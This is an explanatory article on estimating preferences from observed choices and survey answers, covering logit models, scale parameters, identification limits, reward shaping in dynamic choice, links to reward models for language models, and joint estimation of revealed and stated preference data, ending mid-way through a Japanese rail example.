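# Learning human values from observed choices and survey answers under a shared preference model

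## What are revealed choices, stated judgements and a shared preference model?

Economists, transport planners, market researchers and, more recently, developers of AI systems use people's choices and survey answers to estimate their preferences, meaning how much of one thing a person would give up to get more of another. Revealed preference data are records of choices that people made when the consequences were real. Stated preference data are answers to hypothetical choices, rankings, ratings or "what would you do" questions. Louviere, Flynn and Carson make much the same distinction, between behaviour in real markets and preferences that people express in a survey. A shared preference model is a single description of people's tastes that an analyst fits to both kinds of data.

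### One commuter, two records

A commuter rides the bus to work every day. The trip takes 40 minutes and costs £2. She could drive in 30 minutes, but fuel and parking would cost £8. Her travel card log is revealed preference data because it records the choice she actually made.

Her city is considering a rail line that would make the same trip in 25 minutes for £5. A planner sends her a questionnaire asking whether she would take the train on those terms, and whether she would if the fare were £3 or the trip took 35 minutes. Her answers are stated preference data. Until the line opens, they are the only direct evidence about the train that anyone can get from her. She can answer without having to pay the fare or make the trip, so the planner can ask many questions but may hesitate to believe the replies.

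Stated preference questions come in several forms. In 1931, the psychologist Leon Thurstone asked people how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. The usual modern form is closer to shopping, with respondents picking one product from each of a series of menus. *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) gives the example of paper towels, each listed with its price, brand, number of sheets and strength when wet. In other surveys, respondents give the percentage chance that they would take a particular job or retire by a particular date.

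### The random utility model

One kind of model covers both travel card logs and questionnaires. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* lists a customer buying a product and a survey respondent picking a number from 1 to 5 as examples of the same problem, in which someone chooses one option from a set.

The random utility model gives each option a number, its utility, and assumes that the person picks the option with the highest. The analyst then splits that number into two parts:

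U(bus) = V(bus) + ε(bus)

V, the measured part, depends on things the analyst can observe, here minutes and pounds, each multiplied by a weight. The second part, ε, is everything else that affects the choice. For example, the commuter may like reading on the bus or hate reversing into parking spaces. The analyst cannot observe these things, so they treat ε as a random draw.

Suppose the weights are −0.05 for each minute and −0.25 for each pound (invented figures, but they will do for the rest of the example). Then:

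V(bus) = −0.05 × 40 − 0.25 × 2 = −2.5

V(car) = −0.05 × 30 − 0.25 × 8 = −3.5

The bus leads by 1 on the measured part. The commuter drives only if the unseen part favours the car by more than 1, so the chance that she takes the bus is the chance that ε(car) − ε(bus) comes out below 1. To turn that into a number the analyst has to assume something about how the unseen parts vary. The common assumption is that each is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and its main attraction is that the algebra comes out cleanly. The result is the logit formula:

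P(bus) = exp(μV(bus)) / [exp(μV(bus)) + exp(μV(car))]

With more options, the denominator gains a term for each. The symbol μ is the scale parameter, explained below. With μ = 1, the probability of choosing the bus is 73 per cent.

The bus has a 73 per cent probability, but the commuter takes it every day. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), issued with that year's economics prize, contrasts two interpretations of such probabilities. For the psychologists Thurstone and Duncan Luce, choice is itself probabilistic, so the same person on the same terms would sometimes drive. For the economist Daniel McFadden, each person's choice is deterministic, and the randomness represents what the analyst does not know. On McFadden's reading, if a thousand commuters face these times and prices, about 731 take the bus, each for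 definite reasons, and any one of them may take it every morning. In an account for ACCESS Magazine, McFadden described costs and other attributes as setting a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, at which people switch from one option to another.

The formula is the same whether the randomness in the commuter's choices comes from unseen reasons or from slips, so a probability of 73 per cent could reflect either. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn values from choices, because only the unseen reasons are part of what the commuter wants.

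If the train is added as an option, at 25 minutes and £5, its measured utility is −1.25 − 1.25 = −2.5, the same as the bus. The formula then gives the bus and train 42 per cent each and the car 16 per cent. The bus still attracts 2.7 times as many people as the car, as it did before the train was added. In any logit model, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is often implausible. People who like to read on the way to work can also do so on a train, so a new line would probably take more than its proportional share from the bus. As the Royal Swedish Academy explains, later models relax the property. The nested logit allows the unobserved parts of utility to be correlated across similar options. The mixed logit averages over groups of people with different tastes, and can approximate any well-behaved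 random utility model as closely as one likes.

With only two options the logit takes a simpler form. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(μV(bus)) gives

P(bus) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ[V(bus) − V(car)]))

so that the probability depends on nothing but the difference between the two utilities, multiplied by the scale. Statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry model, after a paper of 1952. Developers of AI systems use it with a change of labels. The options are two answers to the same prompt, a person (the rater) marks the better one, and in place of V stands a score that a neural network, the reward model, learns to assign. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from random utility with Gumbel noise, in the way a transport economist would. By the definitions above, most such comparisons are stated data, since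 the rater does not usually have to rely on the answer that wins.

### What the scale parameter does

The scale parameter measures how closely choices follow the measured part of utility. In the Gumbel distribution it is tied directly to the spread of the unseen part: the transport-modelling course TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance as π²/(6μ²), so that doubling μ halves the standard deviation. With the measured gap between bus and car held at 1, this is what follows:

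| Scale μ | Standard deviation of each unseen part | Probability of taking the bus |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | unboundedly large | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 62% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 98% |
| very large | near 0 | 100% |

The commuters' weights on time and money are the same in every row. Only the influence of unmeasured factors changes. The top and bottom rows are limits, which Bierlaire derives for any number of options in *Derivation of the logit model*. As the scale approaches zero, the measured attributes stop affecting the choice and every option becomes equally likely. As the scale grows without bound, the probability of choosing the option with the highest measured utility approaches one.

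### What choices can identify

Economists call a parameter identified if, under the model's assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. The estimate of an identified parameter may still be very rough if it comes from only fifty commuters, but adding more commuters will make it more precise. If the parameter is not identified, data of the same kind from a million more commuters would still not determine its value.

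The level of utility is not identified. Adding 10 to the utility of every option leaves the differences between them, and therefore all the probabilities, unchanged. An analyst can therefore estimate how much better the bus is than the car, but not how good either is. The same is true of reward models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that shifting all rewards by the same amount leaves the fit to the comparisons unchanged, and advise either imposing a normalisation or reading the scores only as rankings and comparisons. The formula also implies that, if raters only compare answers to the same prompt, a score of 3 on one prompt and 5 on another do not show that the second answer is better.

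The scale is not identified either, at least from a single data source. Wherever μ appears in the formula, it multiplies a weight, so commuters with μ = 1 and weights of −0.05 and −0.25 behave exactly like commuters with μ = 2 and weights of −0.025 and −0.125. Bierlaire notes that only the products of scale and weights are identified, and that analysts usually set μ to 1 by convention and report the products as the weights. He warns that the scale still exists, which is easy to forget when applying the estimates to a new setting. Two surveys can report different weights for time only because one set of respondents was noisier.

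Ratios of weights avoid this problem because the scale appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. In the example, 0.05 per minute divided by 0.25 per pound is £0.20 per minute, or £12 for an hour saved. The value is £12 whether μ is 1 or 2. A ratio such as the value of travel time is therefore much better for comparing data sets than the weights themselves.

These results hold only under the model's assumptions, and they depend heavily on the assumption about noise. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, treats the case without any unseen part. Inverse reinforcement learning is the engineering name for estimating what a decision-maker is maximising from its actions, and his leading example is a radar. Without an unseen part, choices can establish only the order of the options, because if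 one utility function fits the data, any increasing transformation of it fits equally well. He therefore looks for a set of possible functions rather than a single best estimate. With the random utility model, the analyst can also estimate that the bus is better by 1, because people divide 73 to 27 and the analyst has assumed a particular distribution for the noise. Under another distribution, the same shares imply a different gap. Measured in standard deviations of the difference between the unseen parts, a 73 per cent share means a gap of 0.55 with Gumbel noise and 0.62 with normal noise. The difference is small here but can be a good deal larger for shares near 0 or 100 per cent, where the shape of the tails matters.

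### From hats and shoes to language models

Thurstone proposed a model of random comparisons in 1927, and four years later he presented work on preferences for hats and shoes at a meeting of the Econometric Society. Ben-Akiva and colleagues report that Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch doubted that answers given outside a market could predict behaviour inside one, and that in 1942 Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman argued that probably no experiment on people could repair the method. Ben-Akiva and colleagues have some sympathy with these critics, because Thurstone had never checked whether answering a questionnaire was enough like spending from a budget. Paul Samuelson's revealed preference analysis of the 1940s suited this scepticism, since it set out when a preference ordering could be recovered from purchases alone. In the early 1970s, McFadden turned the psychologists' probabilistic choice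 into an economic model and applied it to urban travel. Market researchers had continued to use surveys, and in the 1980s they began to present choices that resembled those in shops, which McFadden showed how to analyse with the same tools. According to Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, most economists relied until recently almost entirely on revealed data, except to value natural and cultural resources for people who never use them, because people often do not do what they say they would (the discrepancy called hypothetical bias). Economists are now becoming more open to stated data. Developers of language models adopted the formula for choices between two options without this dispute, and trained on stated comparisons from the start.

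### Three strengths of "shared"

An analyst who fits one preference model to both the commuter's travel card records and her questionnaire answers has to assume that the two have something in common. Researchers differ in how much they assume is shared, and what the questionnaire can contribute depends on this.

The most demanding assumption is that all the parameters are identical, including the scale. If 73 per cent of commuters actually choose the bus over the car, then 73 per cent also choose it in a survey, and the analyst can pool the two data sets without tracking the source of each row. This is hard to believe in general. A questionnaire lists two or three attributes and leaves out factors such as rain and the school run, which could make answers less noisy than behaviour. But bored respondents may answer carelessly, which would make their answers noisier. There is no particular reason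 to expect the two effects to cancel.

A weaker assumption is that the two sets of weights differ only in scale. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026), which studies travel choices with GPS records, follows a method that Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published in 1990. It uses one set of taste weights for both sources, but sets the scale to 1 for actual trips and gives the survey answers a separate scale. If that second scale were 0.5 for the commuters in the example, 62 per cent would choose the bus in the survey and 73 per cent would choose it in practice, yet both sources would put the value of an hour at £12. The Canadian models also include e-scooters and shared electric bikes, which appear only in some of the survey scenarios, like the train in the example. It would count against the assumption if the trips implied £12 an hour and the answers implied £6, because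 no single multiplier can turn one set of weights into the other.

The weakest assumption does not require the weights behind a person's answers to resemble those behind their choices, only that the same person produces both. In the framework of Méango and colleagues, a set of unobserved traits, such as risk aversion or a taste for leisure, drives both what people report and what they later do, and this is the only link between the two. The reports can be badly biased as long as they still distinguish between people with different traits. A job-seeker who gives a 90 per cent chance of accepting every offer differs from one who gives 90 per cent when the wage is high and 10 per cent otherwise, even if both exaggerate their willingness to work. The analyst uses the answers to find people who are alike in ways that ordinary records don't show, and then compares their actual choices.

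This robustness can make forecasting harder, as the commuter's case shows. Under either of the first two assumptions, her answers about the train help to forecast its ridership, because the weights behind them are also the weights behind her behaviour, perhaps after rescaling. Under the third, the analyst needs real decisions by people who faced the terms in question, but nobody has yet been able to board the train.

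## What can neither choices nor survey answers settle alone?

A city could keep every travel card record for ten years and still lack some of the information its planner needs. More records help only if they contain the right variation, and nobody sets fares and timetables to produce that variation.

### Gaps in the travel card records

Suppose every bus trip in the city costs £2 and every car trip £8. A weight of −0.25 per pound then adds 1.5 to the bus's lead over the car for every commuter. An analyst could get the same predictions by setting the weight on money to zero and giving the bus a flat bonus of 1.5. Economists call such a bonus an alternative-specific constant, the part of an option's average utility that its measured attributes do not explain. Both versions fit the records equally well, but if the city raises the bus fare, only the first predicts that fewer commuters will take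 the bus.

Even when prices vary, choices do not always reveal how much a commuter values time. Suppose every operator charges 20p a minute and the commuter's weights are −0.05 per minute and −0.25 per pound. Each extra minute then lowers utility by 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.10. Weights of −0.02 per minute and −0.40 per pound also give 0.10, so choices cannot distinguish the two pairs, although the first implies that an hour is worth £12 and the second £3. Real fares and times are rarely perfectly correlated, so unlimited data would separate the pairs, but a sample of ordinary size may leave almost as wide a range of possible values for an hour as if they were.

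The train is a harder case because nobody has ridden it. Applying the weights estimated from bus and car trips to its 25 minutes and £5 gives the 42 per cent share calculated earlier only if the train's own constant is zero. If people dislike something about the train besides its time and price, and the constant is −1, the share is 21 per cent. A constant of +1 gives 67 per cent. The constant can't be estimated from records of existing trips.

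Unseen traits can bias estimates of what people value even when the attributes vary freely. People who like buses may rent flats near bus stops, so short bus trips go with a taste for buses. An analyst who sees the trip times but not this taste will overestimate how much travel time matters. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, says this kind of problem arises because people sort themselves and markets clear, whereas an experimenter would assign options at random. Economists have corrections for it, some of which use survey answers.

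A questionnaire addresses all four problems because the planner writes the menus. The planner can vary the fare, change time and cost separately, include the train, and assign times and costs at random so that they are unrelated to where respondents chose to live. This control is incomplete, since a respondent who sees a train priced at £10 may assume that it has comfortable seats, but it is still the main reason for asking hypothetical questions.

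### What a purchase leaves open about belief

A woman will pay at most 40 for a course that might lead to a promotion. She may think the chance is 80 per cent and value the promotion at 50, or she may think the chance is 40 per cent and value it at 100. If she goes by the average gain, the course is worth the same to her either way:

0.8 × 50 = 0.4 × 100 = 40

Any belief p fits her behaviour if the promotion is worth 40/p to her. The difference matters if the terms change. If the college could guarantee the promotion, she would pay 50 in the first case and 100 in the second. If it published figures that convinced her that 60 per cent of students win promotion, the most she would pay would fall from 40 to 30 in the first case and rise from 40 to 60 in the second. An analyst who mistook one case for the other would predict a change in the wrong direction.

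We can tell the two cases apart by asking her what she thinks the chance is. If she says 80 per cent, the promotion is worth 50 to her. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) recommends that economists ask about expectations in this way. Many combinations of preferences and expectations may fit the same choices, he notes, and researchers usually deal with this by assuming particular expectations when they could measure them. Manski also notes a difference in vocabulary that explains some of the confusion. He uses "preferences" for preferences over outcomes, such as being promoted, while decision theorists often mean preferences over actions, such as buying the course. Her purchase is good evidence about her preferences over actions but poor evidence about her preferences over outcomes.

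The most common assumption is rational expectations, under which people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate the beliefs from what happened to other students. When people's tastes are obvious, the analyst can instead assume the tastes and infer the beliefs from choices, but few choices outside sport have an objective plain enough for this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could use the directions in which players served as evidence of how they thought each serve affected their chances.

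### Choices over time

Suppose the same woman decides each September whether to study for a professional qualification. If she studies for a year, she qualifies permanently and has nothing further to decide. If she skips the year, she faces the same decision next September. She weighs how the year will feel against the position it will leave her in.

Economists call models of such decisions dynamic discrete choice, and engineers arrive at them through inverse reinforcement learning. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard versions in the two fields are the same model. The value of taking action a in state s is

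Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[W(s′)]

where r, the reward, is the payoff from this year alone, W(s′) is the value of being in whatever state comes next, and E takes the average over the possibilities. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on next year relative to this one. With Gumbel noise and the scale set to 1, her choice probabilities follow the logit formula with Q in the place of measured utility. The commuter's choice of bus or car is the special case in which β is 0.

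As in the commuter's case, the probabilities depend only on differences:

log P(a | s) − log P(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state therefore changes nothing she does, and it is easy to alter the rewards so that this happens. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state and define a new reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

The new reward adds Φ(s) this year and subtracts the discounted Φ of the state she moves to. Next year's reward adds that Φ back and subtracts the next one, and so on, until only the first Φ(s) remains, which is the same whichever action she took. Engineers call this reward shaping, after work by Ng and colleagues in 1999. The economist John Rust had already shown in 1994 that a broad class of changes to utility leaves behaviour in these models unchanged. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete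 Decision Processes*, then worked out how far the ambiguity goes. In Kang's restatement of their result, if the discount factor and the odds of moving between states are known, two rewards produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by a shaping term.

Three accounts of the woman illustrate this with invented figures, where β is 0.9 and the payoff from a skipped year is 0.

| Account | Payoff from a year of study | Payoff from each qualified year | Chance she studies now | Chance she studies if half the class fails |
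|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying is a pleasure | +9 | 0 | 61% | 81% |
| Studying is neutral | 0 | +1 | 61% | 60% |
| Studying is a chore | −9 | +2 | 61% | 23% |

Each row is a shaped version of the others, so all three fit her present behaviour exactly. In the last column the college has toughened its exam, and half of those who study end the year unqualified and free to enrol again. A woman who enjoys studying doesn't mind failing, because she gets another year of it. A woman who studies only for the qualification now has to put up with more of the chore to get it. (Retired people who hold on to their savings pose a similar puzzle, since they may be keeping the money for their heirs or for their own care.)

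Choices alone don't identify the discount factor either. One reward that fits her choices is the logarithm of each action's probability, which here is −0.49 for studying, −0.95 for skipping and 0 once she has qualified. The probabilities in any state add up to one, so the value of every state is log 1 = 0 and the future drops out of the calculation. The logit formula then returns the right probabilities whether β is 0, 0.5 or 0.9, so she might be very patient or might care only about the current year. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use this reward as a convenient stand-in for the true one in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Abbring and Daljord's *Identifying the Discount Factor* credits the general result to Rust and to Magnac and Thesmar.

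Magnac and Thesmar also showed a way to solve this problem. Roughly, the analyst needs something that changes what people can expect later without changing what they get now, such as a pay rise for qualified staff that the employer has announced for three years' time. If applications jump today, people must be looking ahead. The formal condition is harder to check, because the quantity that has to stay fixed is itself a difference in discounted utilities, which can't be observed directly. Many researchers instead assume a value for β, as van der Laan and colleagues do.

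For the rewards, the usual remedy is a normalising action, meaning one action in each state whose reward the analyst declares to be known, often zero. Kang sets out the recovery of the other rewards in three steps, and they are short enough to follow for the student:

1. The ratio of the two probabilities gives the difference in value between studying and skipping, log(0.613/0.387) = 0.46.
2. With the rewards for skipping and for each qualified year both set to zero, being qualified is worth 0. Being unqualified is worth W, where W = 0.9W − log 0.387, so W = 9.49.
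3. Studying is then worth 9.49 + log 0.613 = 9.00. None of this comes from the future, so the reward for a year of study is 9.

The method has returned the first row of the table. It would do so even if the woman hated her studies, because the analyst set the payoff from being qualified to zero at the start.

Kang calls the assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit the behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Each description is right for a different use of the rewards. If the college stays as it is, every row of the table gives the same value for, say, how much better it is for her to study every year than never to study, because shaping adds the same amount to both plans. Once the exam changes, the rows give different values, and people usually want the rewards in order to forecast the effect of a change.

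Some normalisations have a justification beyond convenience. Rust's best-known application, on when to replace bus engines, includes the cost of a new engine in its specification. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, so zero is a reasonable value for leaving. Engineers sometimes require instead that rewards depend only on the state. For the student, this requirement selects the middle row, because it rules out any pleasure or pain in studying itself. Kang shows that one popular method built on this restriction also needs the outcome of every action to be certain, along with conditions on how the states connect and on the success of the training.

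An analyst can also identify rewards up to a constant by observing the same person in two environments whose odds of moving between states differ enough, according to a proof by Cao and colleagues that Rawat and Rust cite. Researchers can rarely get a college to make its exams harder, but they can use a questionnaire to describe a college where half the class fails and ask the woman whether she would still enrol.

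### When people plan badly

So far the woman and the commuter have pursued their aims competently, apart from random errors. Real people also make systematic errors. In a logit model, a commuter who always overestimates how late the bus will run looks like one who dislikes buses.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about a person's preferences without assuming anything about her competence. They divide the person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns her wants into actions. The observer sees only the actions. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that behaviour.

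The theorem allows several explanations for why the commuter takes the bus, some of them strange. She may want to save money and be good at it. She may want nothing and catch the bus by reflex. She may value boarding the bus for its own sake and never consider what follows. Or she may want to waste as much money as possible but plan so badly that she saves it every morning.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that an observer cannot rule out the strange accounts by preferring simple ones. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any account that reproduces the commuter's behaviour contains enough information to compute it, so no account can be much shorter than a bare description of the behaviour. The reflex account is little more than that description, so it is among the simplest. Reversing the sign of both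 the reward and the planner takes only a few more symbols, so an account that gets her wants right and one that gets them exactly backwards are about equally simple.

They also argue that a realistic account must be longer than the strange ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is a conjecture with some plausible support. The other results are proofs, although they depend on the choice of a "reasonable" programming language, and what counts as reasonable is partly a matter of intuition. Even if the conjecture is false, the observer still could not use simplicity to tell a set of values from its negative.

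Watching the commuter in more places does not resolve this ambiguity, which makes it worse than reward shaping. The theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob while holding a very strong hand. She may want the money and think her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These motives are exact opposites in that hand, but both lead her to call. In practice, her friends could tell which motive she had by watching her on other evenings, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that they would be relying on many assumptions about how people behave.

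The result covers only what can be inferred from behaviour with no assumptions, or with a preference for simplicity alone. It does not show that modest assumptions about human error would fail. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions, and they hope that a small set of these would be enough. The logit model already makes a strong normative assumption, that better options are always more likely to be chosen and that errors are not systematically biased.

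### Why asking does not escape the problem

Answering a question is also an action, so the observer can't settle all this by asking the commuter what she wants. The theorem still applies if we add a situation in which she has a questionnaire in front of her, and add ticking "train" to her possible actions. She may tick the box because she would take the train, because she wants the line built for other people, or because it was the first box on the page.

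People's accounts of themselves can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that even the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which many people's choices break the standard rules of rational choice. When the researchers argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. An observer who wanted to use a person's own view of her rationality would have to decide whether to use her view from before the argument or after it.

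A second source therefore helps only with an assumption that links answers to values. In the course example, the assumption is that the woman acts on the chance she reports. If she says 80 per cent out of bravado but acts on 64 per cent, the promotion is worth 62.5 to her, not the 50 her answer implies. For the commuter, the assumption might be that she trades minutes against pounds the same way in a survey as at the bus stop. These assumptions could be false, but they can be easier to defend than the ones they replace. In most settings, it is more believable that people roughly know their own expectations than that those expectations match the true odds.

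Data can sometimes refute the link, as when trips and survey answers put different values on an hour saved. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted how much they were willing to pay for goods. If an irrelevant number shifted survey answers and actual payments by the same amount, the two sources would agree on a figure that reflected both the number and people's values.

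### What the answers lack

Even honest and careful survey respondents leave out information that only real choices can supply, such as market shares. The share of respondents who pick a train depends on which alternatives the planner listed, while the share of commuters who ride it will also depend on habit and on how many have heard of it.

Neither source alone can settle the level of noise, either. If the scale in the survey is half what it is in practice, a planner who applies the survey estimates directly will predict that 23 per cent of commuters will keep driving after the line opens, when the right figure is 16 per cent. The planner could not detect this error from the survey data.

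Finally, if the commuter ticks the wrong survey answer, she doesn't lose £5 or miss a meeting. She therefore has less reason to think hard, and no budget limits how much enthusiasm she can express.

The table below applies when both choices and survey answers follow a random utility model. Its last column gives the additional assumption or data an analyst needs to combine them.

| Parameter | Revealed choices alone | Survey answers alone | What combining them takes |
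|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of weights, such as the value of an hour | Yes, if time and cost vary separately and do not follow unseen traits | Yes, for choices on paper | People make the same trade-offs on paper and in life |
| Scale | Only multiplied by the weights | Only multiplied by the weights, at the survey's noise level | Shared weights, which then identify the ratio of the two scales |
| Constant for an existing option | Yes, from market shares, once the weights are known | Only for the survey's menus | Real market shares |
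| Constant for an option not yet on offer | No | Yes, relative to the rest of the menu | The constant carries over when the option arrives |
| Beliefs | Only if tastes are known | Yes, from a direct question answered accurately | People act on the beliefs they report |
| Discount factor | Only with a variable that shifts the future in the right way | Yes, if the questions create such a variable | People are as patient in life as on paper |
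| Rewards over time | Only up to shaping, given β and the odds of moving between states | More closely, if scenarios vary those odds enough | The same rewards drive answers and actions |
| Values as distinct from planning errors | No | No | A normative assumption about how people err |

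## How are both kinds of data fitted with one set of preferences?

The standard method uses the same preference weights for both sources but gives the survey data its own scale. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa proposed it in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), where they jointly fitted records of people's actual behavior and their stated intentions to switch.

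### One utility function for each source

Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada (1991), in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, write the model as two utility functions:

U(real) = βx + αw + ε(real)

U(survey) = βx + γz + ε(survey)

Attributes that both sources contain, such as time and cost, go into x, with weights β. The main assumption is that β is the same in both lines. Anything that matters only on real trips goes into w, and anything that matters only in the survey goes into z, including features nobody sells yet. The z term can also include survey quirks, such as a tendency to tick whatever the planner seems to be promoting.

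Analysts usually set the scale of real trips to 1, so the survey's scale, μ, is really the ratio of the two scales. With Gumbel noise the two choice probabilities are

P(real choice of i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

P(survey choice of i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

where V is the measured part of utility from the matching line above.

To fit the model, the analyst looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The product of thousands of probabilities is too small a number to handle, so the analyst adds their logarithms instead. A choice to which the model gave a 73 per cent chance contributes ln 0.73 = −0.31, and one to which it gave 27 per cent contributes −1.31. The total is the log-likelihood, and a total closer to zero means a better fit. Joint estimation maximises the sum of the two sources' totals:

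L(α, β, γ, μ) = L_real(α, β) + L_survey(β, γ, μ)

The survey alone yields only the products μβ and μγ. The real trips yield β. Dividing μβ by β gives μ, and dividing μγ by μ gives γ, the weight on the unsold feature, on the scale of real behaviour. Maximising the sum estimates β, μ and γ together, and the survey data also make the estimate of β more precise where fares and times move together in the market.

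The sum counts every recorded choice from either source equally. If each person answers sixteen well-designed survey questions but contributes only one observed trip, the joint weights can therefore end up close to those fitted to the survey alone. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, warn about this and propose a measure of how much information each source contributes.

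At first, ordinary logit software could not fit both data sets together, because μ multiplies other unknowns. Morikawa and colleagues used a special program, but they also describe a method that works with ordinary software. The analyst first fits the survey data alone and uses the resulting weights to compute a score for each option on each real trip. When the real trips are fitted with that score as a variable, its coefficient is about 1/μ. The analyst then multiplies the survey's attributes by the estimate of μ, stacks the two data sets and fits an ordinary logit. With enough data, this converges on the same answer as maximising the sum directly, but the estimates are less precise.

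### Why the constants come from real trips

Analysts usually fit separate alternative-specific constants for each source because a logit model sets these constants so that its predicted shares match those in the data. If the model predicts fewer bus trips than the records contain, raising the bus constant improves the fit until the two numbers are equal. Constants fitted to real trips therefore reproduce market shares, while those fitted to a survey reproduce the shares of survey answers, which depend on whom the planner asked and which options the survey left out.

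A forecast uses the shared weights, the constants from real trips and, if the plan includes a new feature, that feature's weight γ. It doesn't use μ, because it predicts real trips rather than survey answers.

Real trips can't be used to estimate a constant for an option that has never existed. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of High-Speed Railway System on Inter-city Travel Behavior in Vietnam*, used the same equations for mode choice on a proposed rail line from Hanoi to Ho Chi Minh City. They had a year of diaries of real journeys, but they could learn how people felt about the train itself only from the survey.

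### A comfort feature that nobody sells yet

Suppose that 30 per cent of commuters in some city take the train, and the operator is thinking of fitting reclining seats, which no local service has. The analyst has fitted real trips and survey answers separately, with these (invented) results:

| | Per minute | Per pound | Reclining seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trips | −0.04 | −0.20 | no data |
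| Survey answers | −0.06 | −0.30 | +0.45 |
| Survey answers divided by 1.5 | −0.04 | −0.20 | +0.30 |

Both of the survey's shared weights are 1.5 times their real-world counterparts, so the scale ratio is 1.5. This means the respondents' answers were less noisy than the commuters' choices. On the real-world scale, the survey's seat weight of 0.45 becomes 0.45/1.5 = 0.30.

The odds that a commuter takes the train are now 30 to 70, or 0.43. Adding 0.30 to the train's utility multiplies the odds by e^0.30 = 1.35, raising them to 0.58 and the train's share to about 37 per cent. An analyst who forgot the scale and added 0.45 would multiply the odds by 1.57 and forecast a share of 40 per cent. The operator is paying for the gain in passengers, which the unscaled forecast overstates by about half.

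The survey alone is enough to value the seats in money. Its own weights give 0.45/0.30 = £1.50, and the rescaled weights give 0.30/0.20 = £1.50, because the scale cancels. The real trips add an estimate of how strongly ridership responds to a change worth £1.50. If the operator installed the seats and raised the fare by £1.50, the model would predict a share of 30 per cent again.

### Testing whether the weights agree

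The method can be tested only if the two sources share at least two attributes. If time were the only shared attribute, the analyst would divide −0.06 by −0.04, get 1.5 and have nothing to check it against. Cost provides a check because its ratio must also be 1.5 if both sources reflect the same preferences.

If the survey's weight on a pound had been −0.20 instead of −0.30, an hour would be worth £18 in the survey and £12 in the observed choices. The seats would be worth 0.30 going by the time weights and 0.45 going by the cost weights. Joint estimation would still return a single compromise between the two, with no warning that anything was wrong.

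Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published the usual pooling test in 1993. The analyst fits the real trips alone, the survey alone and then both together with shared weights. The joint model has less freedom, so it can't fit better than the separate models, and the test asks whether it fits much worse:

LR = 2 × [(L_real + L_survey) − L_joint]

If the sources share their weights up to scale, and the rest of the model is right, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution in large samples. The degrees of freedom are the number of parameters in the two separate models minus the number in the joint model. With K shared attributes, the separate models need 2K weights and the joint model needs K weights and a scale ratio, so there are K − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example K is 2, which gives one degree of freedom, and at the 5 per cent level the test rejects pooling if LR exceeds 3.84.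 The seats do not change the degrees of freedom because they appear in only one source, so there is no second estimate of their weight to compare with the first.

This is a test of tastes only if the scale ratio is free to vary. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, insist that an analyst rule out a difference in noise before concluding that two sources differ in their weights. Without the scale ratio, the survey respondents in the example would appear to care 50% more about everything.

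### Better trains in a Japanese corridor

Morikawa and colleagues applied the method to a corridor where the journey took two to three hours by rail and four to six by bus or car. Four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages. These trains cost no more to ride than the others and were always full. The operator wanted to know how many bus and car travelers would switch to rail if it upgraded more trains.

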